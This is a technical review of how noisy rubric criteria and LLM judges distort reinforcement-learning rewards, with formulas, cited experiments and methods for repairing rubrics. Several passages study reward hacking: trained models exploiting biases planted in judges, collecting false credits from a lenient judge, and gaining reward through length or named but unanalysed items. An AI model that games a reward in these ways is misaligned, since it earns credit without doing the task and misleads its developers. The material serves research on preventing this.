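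The 75.0% was scored against faults the researchers had inserted, not against expert judgments. The classifier also compared each damaged rubric with its intact original, which a developer checking a new rubric doesn't have. Many of its errors confused subjective language and ungrounded verification, the two faults most relevant to disagreement over a criterion's meaning. The experiment tested whether the signals could identify a fault, not whether raters disagree more when a rubric has it. RIFT is a useful list of faults to look for, but a developer still has to measure agreement.

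Some of the signals can also be higher for badly designed rubrics. Merging several criteria into one raised the rubric's score for relevance to the task, because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. A developer who chose rubrics by that score would end up with more non-atomic criteria.

### Separating wording, responses and values

Raters may disagree because the criterion is unclear, because the response is borderline, or because they want different things from a good answer. Each cause leaves different traces when raters mark the same responses more than once:

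| Cause | Measurement | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Agreement on the same responses under a clearer version of the criterion | Agreement rises |
| Response | Flip rate for each response, plus graded scores | Flips and middling scores cluster on the same responses |
| Raters' values | Response-by-rater and criterion-by-rater variance across repeated runs, with an agreed definition | Raters repeat their verdicts and still disagree |

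Suppose the judge and the pharmacist disagree about whether "a single glass is unlikely to hurt you" is reassuring. If the judge's verdict changes from run to run, the answer is probably borderline for that judge. If both give the same verdict when asked again, the next step is to define "reassuring" for them, for example as calming the patient without understating the risk. If they then agree, that suggests the original wording was the problem. If they still disagree, they may differ about how much risk is acceptable, which rewording the criterion will not settle.

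Borderline responses can also produce steady disagreement if one rater is stricter than the other. In that case, both raters' graded scores will be near the middle of the scale. If one rater gives a response the top score and the other gives it the bottom score, they are applying different standards.

Haiku seems to judge financial advice by a different standard from the other judges. It was fairly consistent across paraphrases, it disagreed with the others mostly in one direction, and it gave a reason that would apply to almost any financial advice. But the criterion asked only whether the response was safe. Defining "safe" as "contains no harmful error" and running the judges again would show whether Haiku was applying a firm standard or filling a gap in the instructions.

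The HealthBench verdicts can't support this kind of diagnosis. In 94.1% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict, so most disagreements are one against one. The data also include no repeated verdicts or alternative wordings. Borgohain and Mariathas's first priority is to show physicians the same cases again. If the physicians often change their own verdicts, more physicians per case would give steadier labels. If they give the same verdicts again, averaging more verdicts would mainly hide a lasting disagreement, and it would be better to report how the physicians split.

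## How an unreliable criterion distorts the reward

The harm an unreliable criterion does to training can depend on its weight. A criterion with a large weight can regularly make the worse of two rollouts score higher, while one with a small weight may never change their order. A developer can estimate the damage from the criteria's weights and flip rates.

### From noisy verdicts to a noisy reward

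When a judge marks one response many times, each verdict on criterion *j* equals the judge's average verdict plus an error *ξ<sub>j</sub>*, which changes from run to run and has variance *τ<sub>j</sub>*². The reward is a weighted average in which criterion *j* has the share *α<sub>j</sub>* = *w<sub>j</sub>*/*W* of the total weight *W*. If the errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of the reward's error is

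$$\text{Var}(\text{noise})=\sum_j \alpha_j^2\,\tau_j^2$$

If a judge returns "met" with probability *p*, its verdicts have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the flip rate, so a flip rate of 10% gives a variance of 0.05. This variance is multiplied by the square of the criterion's share of the weight, so doubling the share quadruples the variance the criterion adds to the reward.

Suppose a developer gives the alcohol warning a weight of 3, the referral 2 and tone 5, and the judge's verdict on tone is as random as a fair coin flip. The verdict has a variance of 0.25 and tone has half the total weight, so the noise in the reward has a variance of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the weights from Gunjal and colleagues, tone had only 0.15 of the total weight, and the same random verdict would give a standard deviation of 0.075.

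If the errors are not independent, the formula also needs their covariances, as it does for any weighted total in generalizability theory:

$$\text{Var}(\text{noise})=\sum_j \alpha_j^2\,\tau_j^2+2\sum_{j<k}\alpha_j\,\alpha_k\,\text{Cov}(\xi_j,\xi_k)$$

A judge that misreads one sentence may wrongly mark both the warning and tone criteria as met, which makes their covariance positive. A halo effect can do the same.

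Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, simplify the first formula by assuming that every criterion is equally noisy. The noise variance is then *τ*² divided by the effective number of criteria:

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{W^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Ten equally weighted criteria have an effective number of 10, so the reward has a tenth of the noise variance of a single verdict. Three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 5 have an effective number of 2.6 rather than 3, because tone has half the total weight.

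Bhattarai and colleagues use this result to argue for scoring criteria separately instead of asking a judge for one overall score. They add that correlated errors do not average out. If *m* criteria have equal weights and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the noise variance is

$$\text{Var}(\text{noise})=\tau^2\,\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

With ten criteria and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.28*τ*², the same as with about 3.6 independent criteria. However many criteria the developer adds, the variance can't fall below 0.2*τ*², the level for five independent criteria. The judge used by Bhattarai and colleagues scored the whole rubric in one call. Its errors were probably not independent, because the essay audit found that scoring in a single call made scores on different competencies more correlated.

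Averaging over judges has the same limit if the judges share errors. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. Shared errors could explain this, but so could the inclusion of weaker judges in the average.

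### When noise reverses a ranking

Suppose response X warns against alcohol and response Y does not, and both recommend a pharmacist. The weights are again 3, 2 and 5, and each tone verdict is a fair coin. Four outcomes are equally likely:

| Tone verdict on X | Tone verdict on Y | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| met | unmet | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| unmet | met | 0.5 | 0.7 |
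| unmet | unmet | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Y outscores X in the third case, so 25% of comparisons favor the answer without the warning.

Averaging three tone verdicts per response reduces this probability to 11%, because Y then needs at least two more "met" verdicts than X, which happens in 7 of 64 equally likely combinations. Averaging five verdicts reduces it to about 1%, with ties in another 4% of cases. Taking the majority of three verdicts leaves it at 25%, because the majority of three fair coin flips is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

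Halving the weight of tone to 2.5 removes the problem, because tone can no longer outweigh the 3 points for the warning. But it also changes the ranking when the verdicts on tone are correct. With the original weights, a reassuring answer without a warning beats a cold answer with one, by 0.7 to 0.5, but with the lower weight it loses. The developer must therefore make a value judgment about whether tone should ever outweigh the warning.

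The reversals also depend on the two tone errors being independent. If a single coin flip decided both tone verdicts, X would always score 0.3 more than Y. Errors in the same direction therefore do no harm across responses to one prompt, although they do across the criteria of one response.

### What group normalization removes and magnifies

A strict judge seldom lowers every rollout's reward by the same amount, so subtracting the group's mean does not remove the whole effect of severity, but it can remove part of it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier (any program or judge that supplies the reward) with separate rates of false positives and false negatives. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a share *f* of the responses that fail a criterion and misses a share *m* of those that meet it. If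 *c* is the correct verdict, 1 or 0, the judge's average verdict is

$$E[\text{verdict}]=f+(1-f-m)\,c$$

Because *f* is the same for every rollout, subtracting the group's mean removes it. This leaves the true difference multiplied by 1 − *f* − *m*, so an unreliable criterion loses part of its weight on average. With a fair coin, *f* and *m* are both 0.5, so the multiplier is zero and Tone's 5 points only add noise to the ranking.

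This cancellation requires the error rates to be the same for all responses that truly meet the criterion, and the same for all that don't. Errors specific to one response remain, and they affect the whole group. In the first section's example, rollouts A and B warned against alcohol and C and D did not. Here is what happens if the judge wrongly credits C with a warning:

| Rollout | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the error | Advantage with the error |
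|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.35 | −1.25 | 0.35 | −1.69 |

Only C's reward is wrong, but all four advantages change. Training now reinforces C as strongly as A and reinforces B very little.

Criteria often get the same verdict on every rollout and cancel out, as the referral does here. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received identical verdicts across a group, depending on the dataset and the model being trained. Only the remaining criteria affect the ranking, so their reliability matters more than the rubric's average reliability.

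Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify noise when the rollouts' rewards are nearly equal. Suppose 16 rollouts deserve the same reward, but the judge wrongly marks one as failing the tone criterion. That rollout gets an advantage of −3.87, and the others get +0.26 each. These values are the same whether tone has 15% or 50% of the weight, because the error is the only source of variation in the rewards. According to *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026), no advantage in a group of *G* rollouts can exceed √(*G* − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 rollouts, so even an error on a minor criterion can have the largest effect GRPO allows.

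*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a more general result, that the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. One remedy is Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains. With Dr. GRPO, the wrong tone verdict would give an advantage of −0.14 if tone had 15% of the weight and −0.47 if it had half.

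*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested omitting the division. This improved both the quality and the variety of the trained model's answers when rewards came from a learned reward model, which gives noisy scores on a continuous scale. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. These results fit the explanation that the division does harm mainly when rewards are noisy and close together.

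Reliability for training should be estimated from rollouts to the same prompt, because GRPO discards variance between prompts. In two of the datasets used by Yazdani and colleagues, only 16% to 18% of the variance in the ordinary weighted reward was within groups of eight rollouts, and the rest was between prompts. If random error makes up 5% of the total variance, the overall reliability coefficient is 0.95. But nearly all of that error is within groups, where it accounts for about 30% of the variance, so the reliability that matters for GRPO is only about 0.7.

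### Difficulty, discrimination and reliability

Yazdani and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT). It adapts item response theory, which testing organizations use to analyze exam questions. RRT assumes that one underlying quality, *z*, determines how likely a response is to meet each criterion:

$$P(\text{met})=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty *b<sub>j</sub>* is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* determines how steeply that chance rises with quality.

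Reliability is distinct from both properties. A judge might mark "Uses British spelling" with perfect consistency, but the criterion would have almost no discrimination if spelling had nothing to do with the quality of medical advice. The referral criterion is so easy that it separates few answers, however consistently the judge marks it. Noise flattens the curve and so reduces discrimination, and a criterion marked by coin flips has none. A low discrimination estimate could therefore mean that a criterion is erratic or irrelevant, and only repeated verdicts can distinguish the two.

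RRT's reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts on a response, under a normal prior on quality. It doesn't use the developer's weights. A neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and training updates the network with new verdicts. Surprising verdicts affect the reward most. If a response has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, a "met" verdict pulls the estimate up nine times as strongly as an "unmet" verdict pulls it down. A false "met" on a hard criterion can therefore inflate the reward substantially.

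To measure noise, Yazdani and colleagues had a judge mark each response three times on each criterion. They called a criterion uncertain if between 10% and 90% of 48 rollouts met it. The last column below shows how often two rollouts with different rewards kept their order across the repeated verdicts, using the ordinary weighted reward:

| Dataset | Agreement, all criteria | Agreement, uncertain criteria | Pairs that kept their order |
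|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 94.6% | 90.5% | 77.5% |
| Science | 95.0% | 90.3% | 70.6% |
| RaR Science | 95.2% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The judge's verdicts flipped about twice as often on the uncertain criteria, which are the ones that separate rollouts, and between 22% and 36% of the pairs did not keep their order. This happened even though the judge's kappas, from 0.86 to 0.88, were very high by the usual standards. So a flip rate of 5% can make a large share of the training signal unstable. The flip rate was only about 2.5% in a larger sample, so the instability may often be smaller.

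RRT was somewhat more stable. With RRT, the share of all pairs that had different rewards and kept their order rose from 54.1% to 59.5%, partly because there were fewer ties. This version of RRT estimated difficulty and discrimination separately for each rubric from 48 stored rollouts, so the result does not directly apply to the version used in training.

In a second test of the same version, Yazdani and colleagues deliberately corrupted verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with the correct ones. They used cosine similarity, which is 100% when two sets of advantages point in the same direction and 0% when they are unrelated. When the reward was simply the share of criteria met and the errors were confined to a fixed 30% of the criteria, even the lowest level of corruption reduced the similarity to between 52% and 69%.

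Whether RRT helped depended on where the errors fell. The table shows its advantage over the simple reward at a higher level of corruption, with the number of errors matched between rows. Each test combined a dataset, a model and a group size, and the last two columns count clear differences:

| Corrupted verdicts | RRT's advantage (points) | Tests where RRT was better | Tests where RRT was worse |
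|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of criteria, both directions | +5.1 | 19 | 0 |
| Least discriminating criteria | +2.0 | 8 | 0 |
| All criteria, too lenient | +0.7 | 15 | 0 |
| All criteria, both directions | −0.8 | 0 | 17 |
| Longer responses, too lenient | −1.2 | 0 | 19 |

RRT can estimate a low discrimination for criteria where errors are concentrated and give them less influence, but when errors are spread evenly, no criterion stands out to be discounted. Leniency toward long responses is probably the worst case because it affects many criteria at once, and the model then measures length as if it were quality.

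On Qwen3.5-4B, RRT raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points more than ordinary GRPO did, but on two other models the difference was only −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7 points could reflect luck as well as the method. RRT produced shorter answers than ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. It also reduced the amount of judging. When the judge marked only half the criteria, chosen for how informative they were likely to be, the average score on Qwen3.5-4B stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric.

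RRT's main weakness is that it assumes a rubric's criteria all measure one quality. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to such rubrics, but the average correlation between two criteria's verdicts within a prompt was only 0.04 to 0.12. Discrimination measures how well a criterion agrees with the rest of the rubric, which is different from how much it matters. If warning about alcohol is unrelated to sounding reassuring, RRT may therefore treat one of these criteria as uninformative even though the developer wants both.

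### A bound on the chance of a wrong ranking

Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often a rubric ranks the worse of two responses first. They treat each criterion as casting a vote for one response, and make two assumptions about the votes. The first is that every criterion favors the better response on average, by an edge *μ<sub>k</sub>* above zero. If votes are worth +1 or −1, a criterion that is right 65% of the time has an edge of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The second is that the remainder of each vote is noise that averages zero, seldom takes extreme values and is not perfectly correlated between criteria. Then

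$$P(\text{wrong ranking})\le\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\mu_k\right)^2}{2V}\right)$$

where *V* measures the spread of the weighted noise. If *m* criteria have equal weights, edges and noise, and any two have a noise correlation of *ρ*, this becomes

$$P(\text{wrong ranking})\le\exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

The term in square brackets also limited averaging in the formula for reward noise. With 20 independent criteria, an edge of 0.3 and *σ*² = 1, the limit is 41%. With a correlation of 0.2, it rises to 83%, and an unlimited number of criteria would lower it only to 80%.

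The bound is loose. Twenty independent criteria that are each right 65% of the time would produce a wrong ranking or a tie in only 12% of comparisons. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing rubrics than for predicting an error rate.

*V* also requires care. Shen and colleagues write it using the covariance matrix of the noise, but the proof requires a variance proxy, which also accounts for rare, extreme errors and can be larger than the variance. Suppose a rubric has a single criterion that is right 99% of the time, so its edge is 0.98 and its variance is 0.04. Using the variance would give an upper limit of about 5 errors in a million, although the true error rate is 1 in 100.

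A coin-flip criterion has an edge of zero, so it adds to *V* without adding to the numerator, and removing it tightens the bound. If a criterion favors the worse response more often than the better one, its edge is negative and the first assumption fails. A criterion can lose a positive edge during training, because the edge depends on the responses, which training changes.

### Errors in one direction

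Random errors push the model in different directions on different rollouts, so they largely cancel out over many training steps. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to rewards from unit tests, which are small programs that check code. The trained model's best score was 0.89 when the false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5%, and 0.87 when both were 30%. When both were 50%, the verdicts contained no information, but the best score was still 0.78. Relative to that baseline, training with 30% errors kept about four-fifths of the improvement seen with 5% errors. Nearly every setting was run only once, and reporting the best checkpoint favors noisy runs, so these figures may understate the harm.

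Errors that consistently favor one kind of response do not cancel out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a verifier that accepted wrong numerical answers within a certain distance of the right one. When the range of accepted answers was halved and placed entirely on one side of the right answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the reward pushed the model toward consistent over- or underestimates. A verifier's average error rate before training can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will harm training.

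False positives are usually more dangerous than false negatives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a false positive lets the model earn the reward without doing the task, while a false negative withholds the reward from a good answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that rubric judges mostly make false positives.

Mahmoud and colleagues showed what this can do in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and compared both with a panel of three leading models. They measured the judges' errors before training, as a share of all verdicts. During training, they looked at the criteria that a judge had newly credited since the checkpoint 25 steps earlier, and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

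| Judge and subject | Wrongly met | Wrongly unmet | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the GPT-4o-mini judge was wrong on 17% of all verdicts before training, but by the end of training the panel rejected 65% of the new credits the judge gave. The rise was similar for two larger models trained with the same judge.

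Part of the rise may be due to random false positives, which make up more of the total once a model stops improving and earns few new credits legitimately. But the HealthBench scores, assigned by a different model, suggest that the answers also got worse. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it kept nearly all of its gain to the end. Each setup had only one training run. The panel consisted of language models, though its unanimous rejections agreed fairly well with experts' verdicts in a separate check.

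The most common mistake, in about a third of the cases, was to accept a response that met only one part of a criterion with several requirements. If a judge marks "Warns against alcohol and recommends a pharmacist" as met whenever the response recommends a pharmacist, it trains the model to treat the warning as optional. Repeated judging won't reveal this error if the judge makes it on every run.

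GRPO can reinforce only what some rollout already does, so models don't exploit every bias. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit, so a short training run could fail to reveal a bias that a longer one would.

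Developers can also test for one-directional errors before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how a rubric reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point, a rough measure of the noise. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its key recommendation and gaining an irrelevant term.

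After a model was trained on this kind of reward, its answers passed with a judge from the training judge's model family but failed with another judge on nearly half of a set of physician-written criteria, up from about a quarter before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline in answer quality mainly to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. That weakness would remain even if the judge made no errors. When the reward instead required all the criteria in a group to be met, with their wording unchanged, the model recovered about a third of the loss.

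## Rewriting, removing and reweighting unreliable criteria

A developer who finds an unreliable criterion can reword it, remove it, give it less weight or replace the judge with a program. Rewording seems the obvious choice when judges disagree about what a criterion means. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a language model could reword criteria without human labels.

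### Rewriting the criteria that divide judges

Han and Kim used three datasets with existing human ratings: SummEval, the physician verdicts from HealthBench, and USR Topical-Chat, in which people rated chatbot replies on six qualities. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Claude Opus 5.5 also served as the editor. It first split the SummEval and USR guidelines into smaller criteria. Together with HealthBench's 34, these made 75 criteria. The judges then marked 20% of the data on every criterion and gave a short reason for each verdict.

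A criterion's disagreement rate is like a flip rate, but compares pairs of judges instead of pairs of runs. For each quality, Han and Kim selected the criteria with the highest disagreement rates, up to five and never more than half of that quality's criteria. The editor rewrote each selected criterion once, after reading the responses the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples of responses that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

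Any rewording might raise agreement, especially if it adds examples, so as a control the editor followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from those not selected. Each version of the rubrics had 23 rewritten criteria. The judges then scored the other 80% of the data. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

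| Dataset | Change in judges' alpha | Alpha compared with random rewriting | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure of agreement for each dataset, so its rows are not comparable with one another.

Rewriting met the standard for an effect only on SummEval. Random rewriting barely changed alpha there, so it mattered which criteria the editor rewrote. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change, and the interval (−0.037 to 0.021) rules out all but a small gain. The apparent drop on HealthBench was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

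Targeted rewriting led to slightly lower agreement with people than random rewriting on all three datasets, by 0.007 to 0.022. The intervals for all three differences included zero, so this is weak evidence of harm.

Splitting the guidelines accounts for part of the SummEval result. Before any rewording, the split lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556 and the rank correlation with experts from 0.501 to 0.480. Targeted rewriting then raised the correlation to 0.494, and random rewriting raised it to 0.516. The rewording itself may therefore have helped a little, though sampling error could explain all of these differences.

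HealthBench was a weak test of rewriting because the five rewritten criteria accounted for only 15% of the evaluated verdicts. Alpha on those criteria would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise overall alpha by 0.05. The five criteria also lacked suitable examples.

Higher agreement between judges also did not mean that each judge scored more consistently. On SummEval, the share of repeated scores that differed fell from 10% to 5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but rose from 6% to 9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

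Agreement rose more among the three small judges from different companies (average weighted kappa from 0.58 to 0.65) than among the three Claude judges (from 0.71 to 0.76). This suggests that the Claude editor's wording did not suit only the Claude judges.

### A criterion that judges marked backwards

Measuring disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all make, and a preliminary check by Han and Kim found such an error. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Given a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked the criterion as met. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after correctly explaining that the response failed, while GPT-6 Luna gave no explanation.

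The selection rule later picked five other HealthBench criteria. A developer could avoid this kind of error by asking the judge whether the response requests more information and having a program reverse the answer.

### Edits that bring models closer to people

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) directly measured agreement between a model and human raters in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They kept existing human ratings fixed and edited only the rubric given to the model. For school essays, they added context and three sample essays (strong, middling and weak), and had the model mark each criterion in a separate call.

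With these edits, GPT-4o's rank correlation with people rose on all 13 essay criteria. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 0.1. On word choice for one essay prompt, for example, the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.55. But a rewrite that helps one judge can hurt another. On the same criterion, Llama 3.1 70B did better with separate calls alone (0.55) than with the examples and context added (0.51).

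On a second task, judging whether responses followed instructions, examples made little difference and separate calls produced nearly all of the improvement. Huynh and colleagues point out that these examples were responses to other instructions and came with different questions. For the painkiller rubric, a sample answer about the same painkiller would probably help more than one about a sprained ankle. The experiment can't show how much the examples contributed on the essays, because the edited rubrics also added context.

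Splitting a broad criterion into parts did not reliably help either. On the essay prompt with the most complicated scoring guide, GPT-4o mostly agreed better with people on the separate criteria than on the overall score, but on the two prompts with simpler guides it mostly agreed worse. These comparisons involve different human ratings, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the small losses that Han and Kim saw after splitting the SummEval guidelines. A developer who splits a criterion to fix RIFT's non-atomic fault should therefore check that agreement has improved.

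*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rewrite criteria that starts from a person's verdict. The criterion's author marks a response by hand and compares that verdict with the judge's. If they differ because the wording is ambiguous, the author revises it. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a criterion asked a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". Rewording the criterion to specify the repetition of initial stressed consonants fixed the problem.

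The second check is particularly useful for one-sided criteria such as the referral, because deleting the recommendation from ten answers produces ten failures with little effort.

Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on about 900 tasks whose criteria had passed these checks. The share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. They ran the training once and did not compare it with training on unchecked criteria, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the checks.

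### Removing criteria on which judges are seldom unanimous

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, remove unreliable criteria instead of rewriting them. They assume that each criterion has an unknown probability *q* that all the judges will give the same verdict on a response. Before seeing any verdicts, they treat every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the judges are then unanimous on *n*<sub>agree</sub> of *n*<sub>total</sub> responses, *q* follows a beta distribution with the mean

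$$\hat q=\frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

In the strictest version, a criterion stays in the rubric only if this estimate is at least 0.80. Suppose three judges mark 16 answers to the painkiller question:

| Criterion | Unanimous verdicts | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol warning | 14 of 16 | 15/18 = 0.83 | Keep |
| Referral | 15 of 16 | 16/18 = 0.89 | Keep |
| Tone | 9 of 16 | 10/18 = 0.56 | Remove |

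The formula pulls estimates from small samples toward 0.5. A criterion rated on two responses gets an estimate of only 0.75 even if the verdicts on both are unanimous, so it would not be kept.

An earlier method kept a criterion only if the judges were unanimous on every response, so criteria tested on more responses were more likely to be removed. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 4.5% of responses, they are unanimous on about 87% of responses. Only a quarter of criteria would then be kept after ten responses, and about 6% after twenty, even if all of them were well written.

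However, the estimate does not correct for chance. Three judges who each mark the criterion as met on a random 95% of answers will be unanimous on about 86% of answers and pass the threshold. Chen and colleagues remove criteria with constant verdicts in a separate step, but criteria with nearly constant verdicts can remain. The method also needs at least three judges, because with two, unanimity is just raw agreement.

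On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, filtering at 0.80 raised the judges' kappa with the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. On two sets of financial research tasks, kappa rose from 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.97 on both, but language models had supplied the gold labels, so those gains show only better agreement between models.

Kappa rose because the filter removed the criteria that divided the judges, not because any criterion became easier to mark. Unanimity also did not reliably predict which criteria people and models would agree on. On the legal tasks, the correlation between a criterion's estimate and its agreement with the human labels was 0.127, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial tasks. The judges were more lenient than people on the legal tasks. They marked 56% to 63% of verdicts as met, while people marked 47%, and filtering did not fully remove this mismatch.

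### What a shorter rubric leaves out

Filtering removed more than half of the financial criteria, leaving 286 of 624 in one set and 81 of 195 in the other. The remaining criteria may not cover what the developer cares about most.

Filtering criteria by agreement could remove important ones. In the psychosis study by Reese and colleagues, judges had the most trouble deciding whether a response embellishes a delusion, one of the most dangerous things a chatbot can do in that situation. In the comparison of research reports by Rao and Callison-Burch, two judges' kappa was lowest on the core findings of the strongest system. Filtering could therefore remove the criteria a developer needs to compare the best answers. This problem could grow during training, as the model's answers improve and fewer plainly fail.

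Removing a criterion also changes what training rewards. Without the tone criterion, rollouts A and B from the first section would get the same reward, and training would no longer discourage the model from sounding cold. A developer who removes the criterion can still have people occasionally mark tone on a sample of responses to check whether it is getting worse.

Another approach selects criteria by how well they match human preferences. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one, and kept a criterion only if it gave the chosen response the higher score often enough. A length criterion, for instance, distinguishes the responses in many pairs but may favor the chosen one only half the time.

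With this selection, judges using the rubric identified the preferred response 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%, but alpha between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.499. Selecting criteria for agreement with people can therefore produce a different rubric from selecting them for agreement between judges.

### Reweighting criteria and judges

Giving an unreliable criterion less weight is a milder form of removal. The bound that Shen and colleagues derived on the chance of a wrong ranking implies a set of weights. If the noise in different criteria is independent, the bound is lowest when

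$$w_k\propto\frac{\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

where *μ<sub>k</sub>* is again the edge of criterion *k* and *σ<sub>k</sub>*² is the variance of its noise. A criterion that favors the better response 80% of the time would get about 2.8 times the weight of one that does so 65% of the time.

These weights don't account for importance, so a critical warning that judges often misread would count for less than a trivial point they always get right. The developer also needs human labels of which response is better to estimate *μ<sub>k</sub>*.

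Chen and colleagues weight the surviving criteria by how much information they give about differences in quality. In their model, this information is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance that a response meets the criterion. A criterion that 93% of responses meet would get about a quarter of the weight of one that half of them meet, if both are otherwise equally good at separating strong responses from weak ones. To avoid counting reliability twice, they use it only to decide which criteria to keep.

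Neither Han and Kim nor Chen and colleagues trained a model on their repaired rubrics, and Roy and colleagues leave that test to future work. Studies of reweighting have tested the effect on training, with mixed results. Yazdani and colleagues report that Rubric Response Theory improved on ordinary GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard medical and science criteria, although the average gains were much smaller. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge chose for each task with one fixed set. The two approaches gave similar results on all three models, and the fixed weights did slightly better overall on safety.

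Changing the written weights may also have less effect than a developer expects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges whose scores come from token probabilities and so can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a judge typically scores the alcohol warning at 0.95 when present and 0.05 when absent, but scores tone at 0.60 for a reassuring answer and 0.40 for a cold one. With equal weights, the warning moves the reward 4.5 times as much as tone, even though the judge correctly scores better answers higher on both criteria.

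Liu and colleagues weighted judges instead of criteria. Each judge rated a response from 1 to 5 against the whole rubric. The researchers calculated an expected rating and a variance from the probabilities the judge assigned to the five ratings, and gave the judge a weight of 1/(1 + variance). If one judge assigns all its probability to 4 and another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.67 instead of 3.5. When the judges differed too much, the researchers set the response's reward to the group's mean, so that its advantage was zero and it had no direct effect on training.

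A model trained with both methods scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores were almost the same (0.412 and 0.406).

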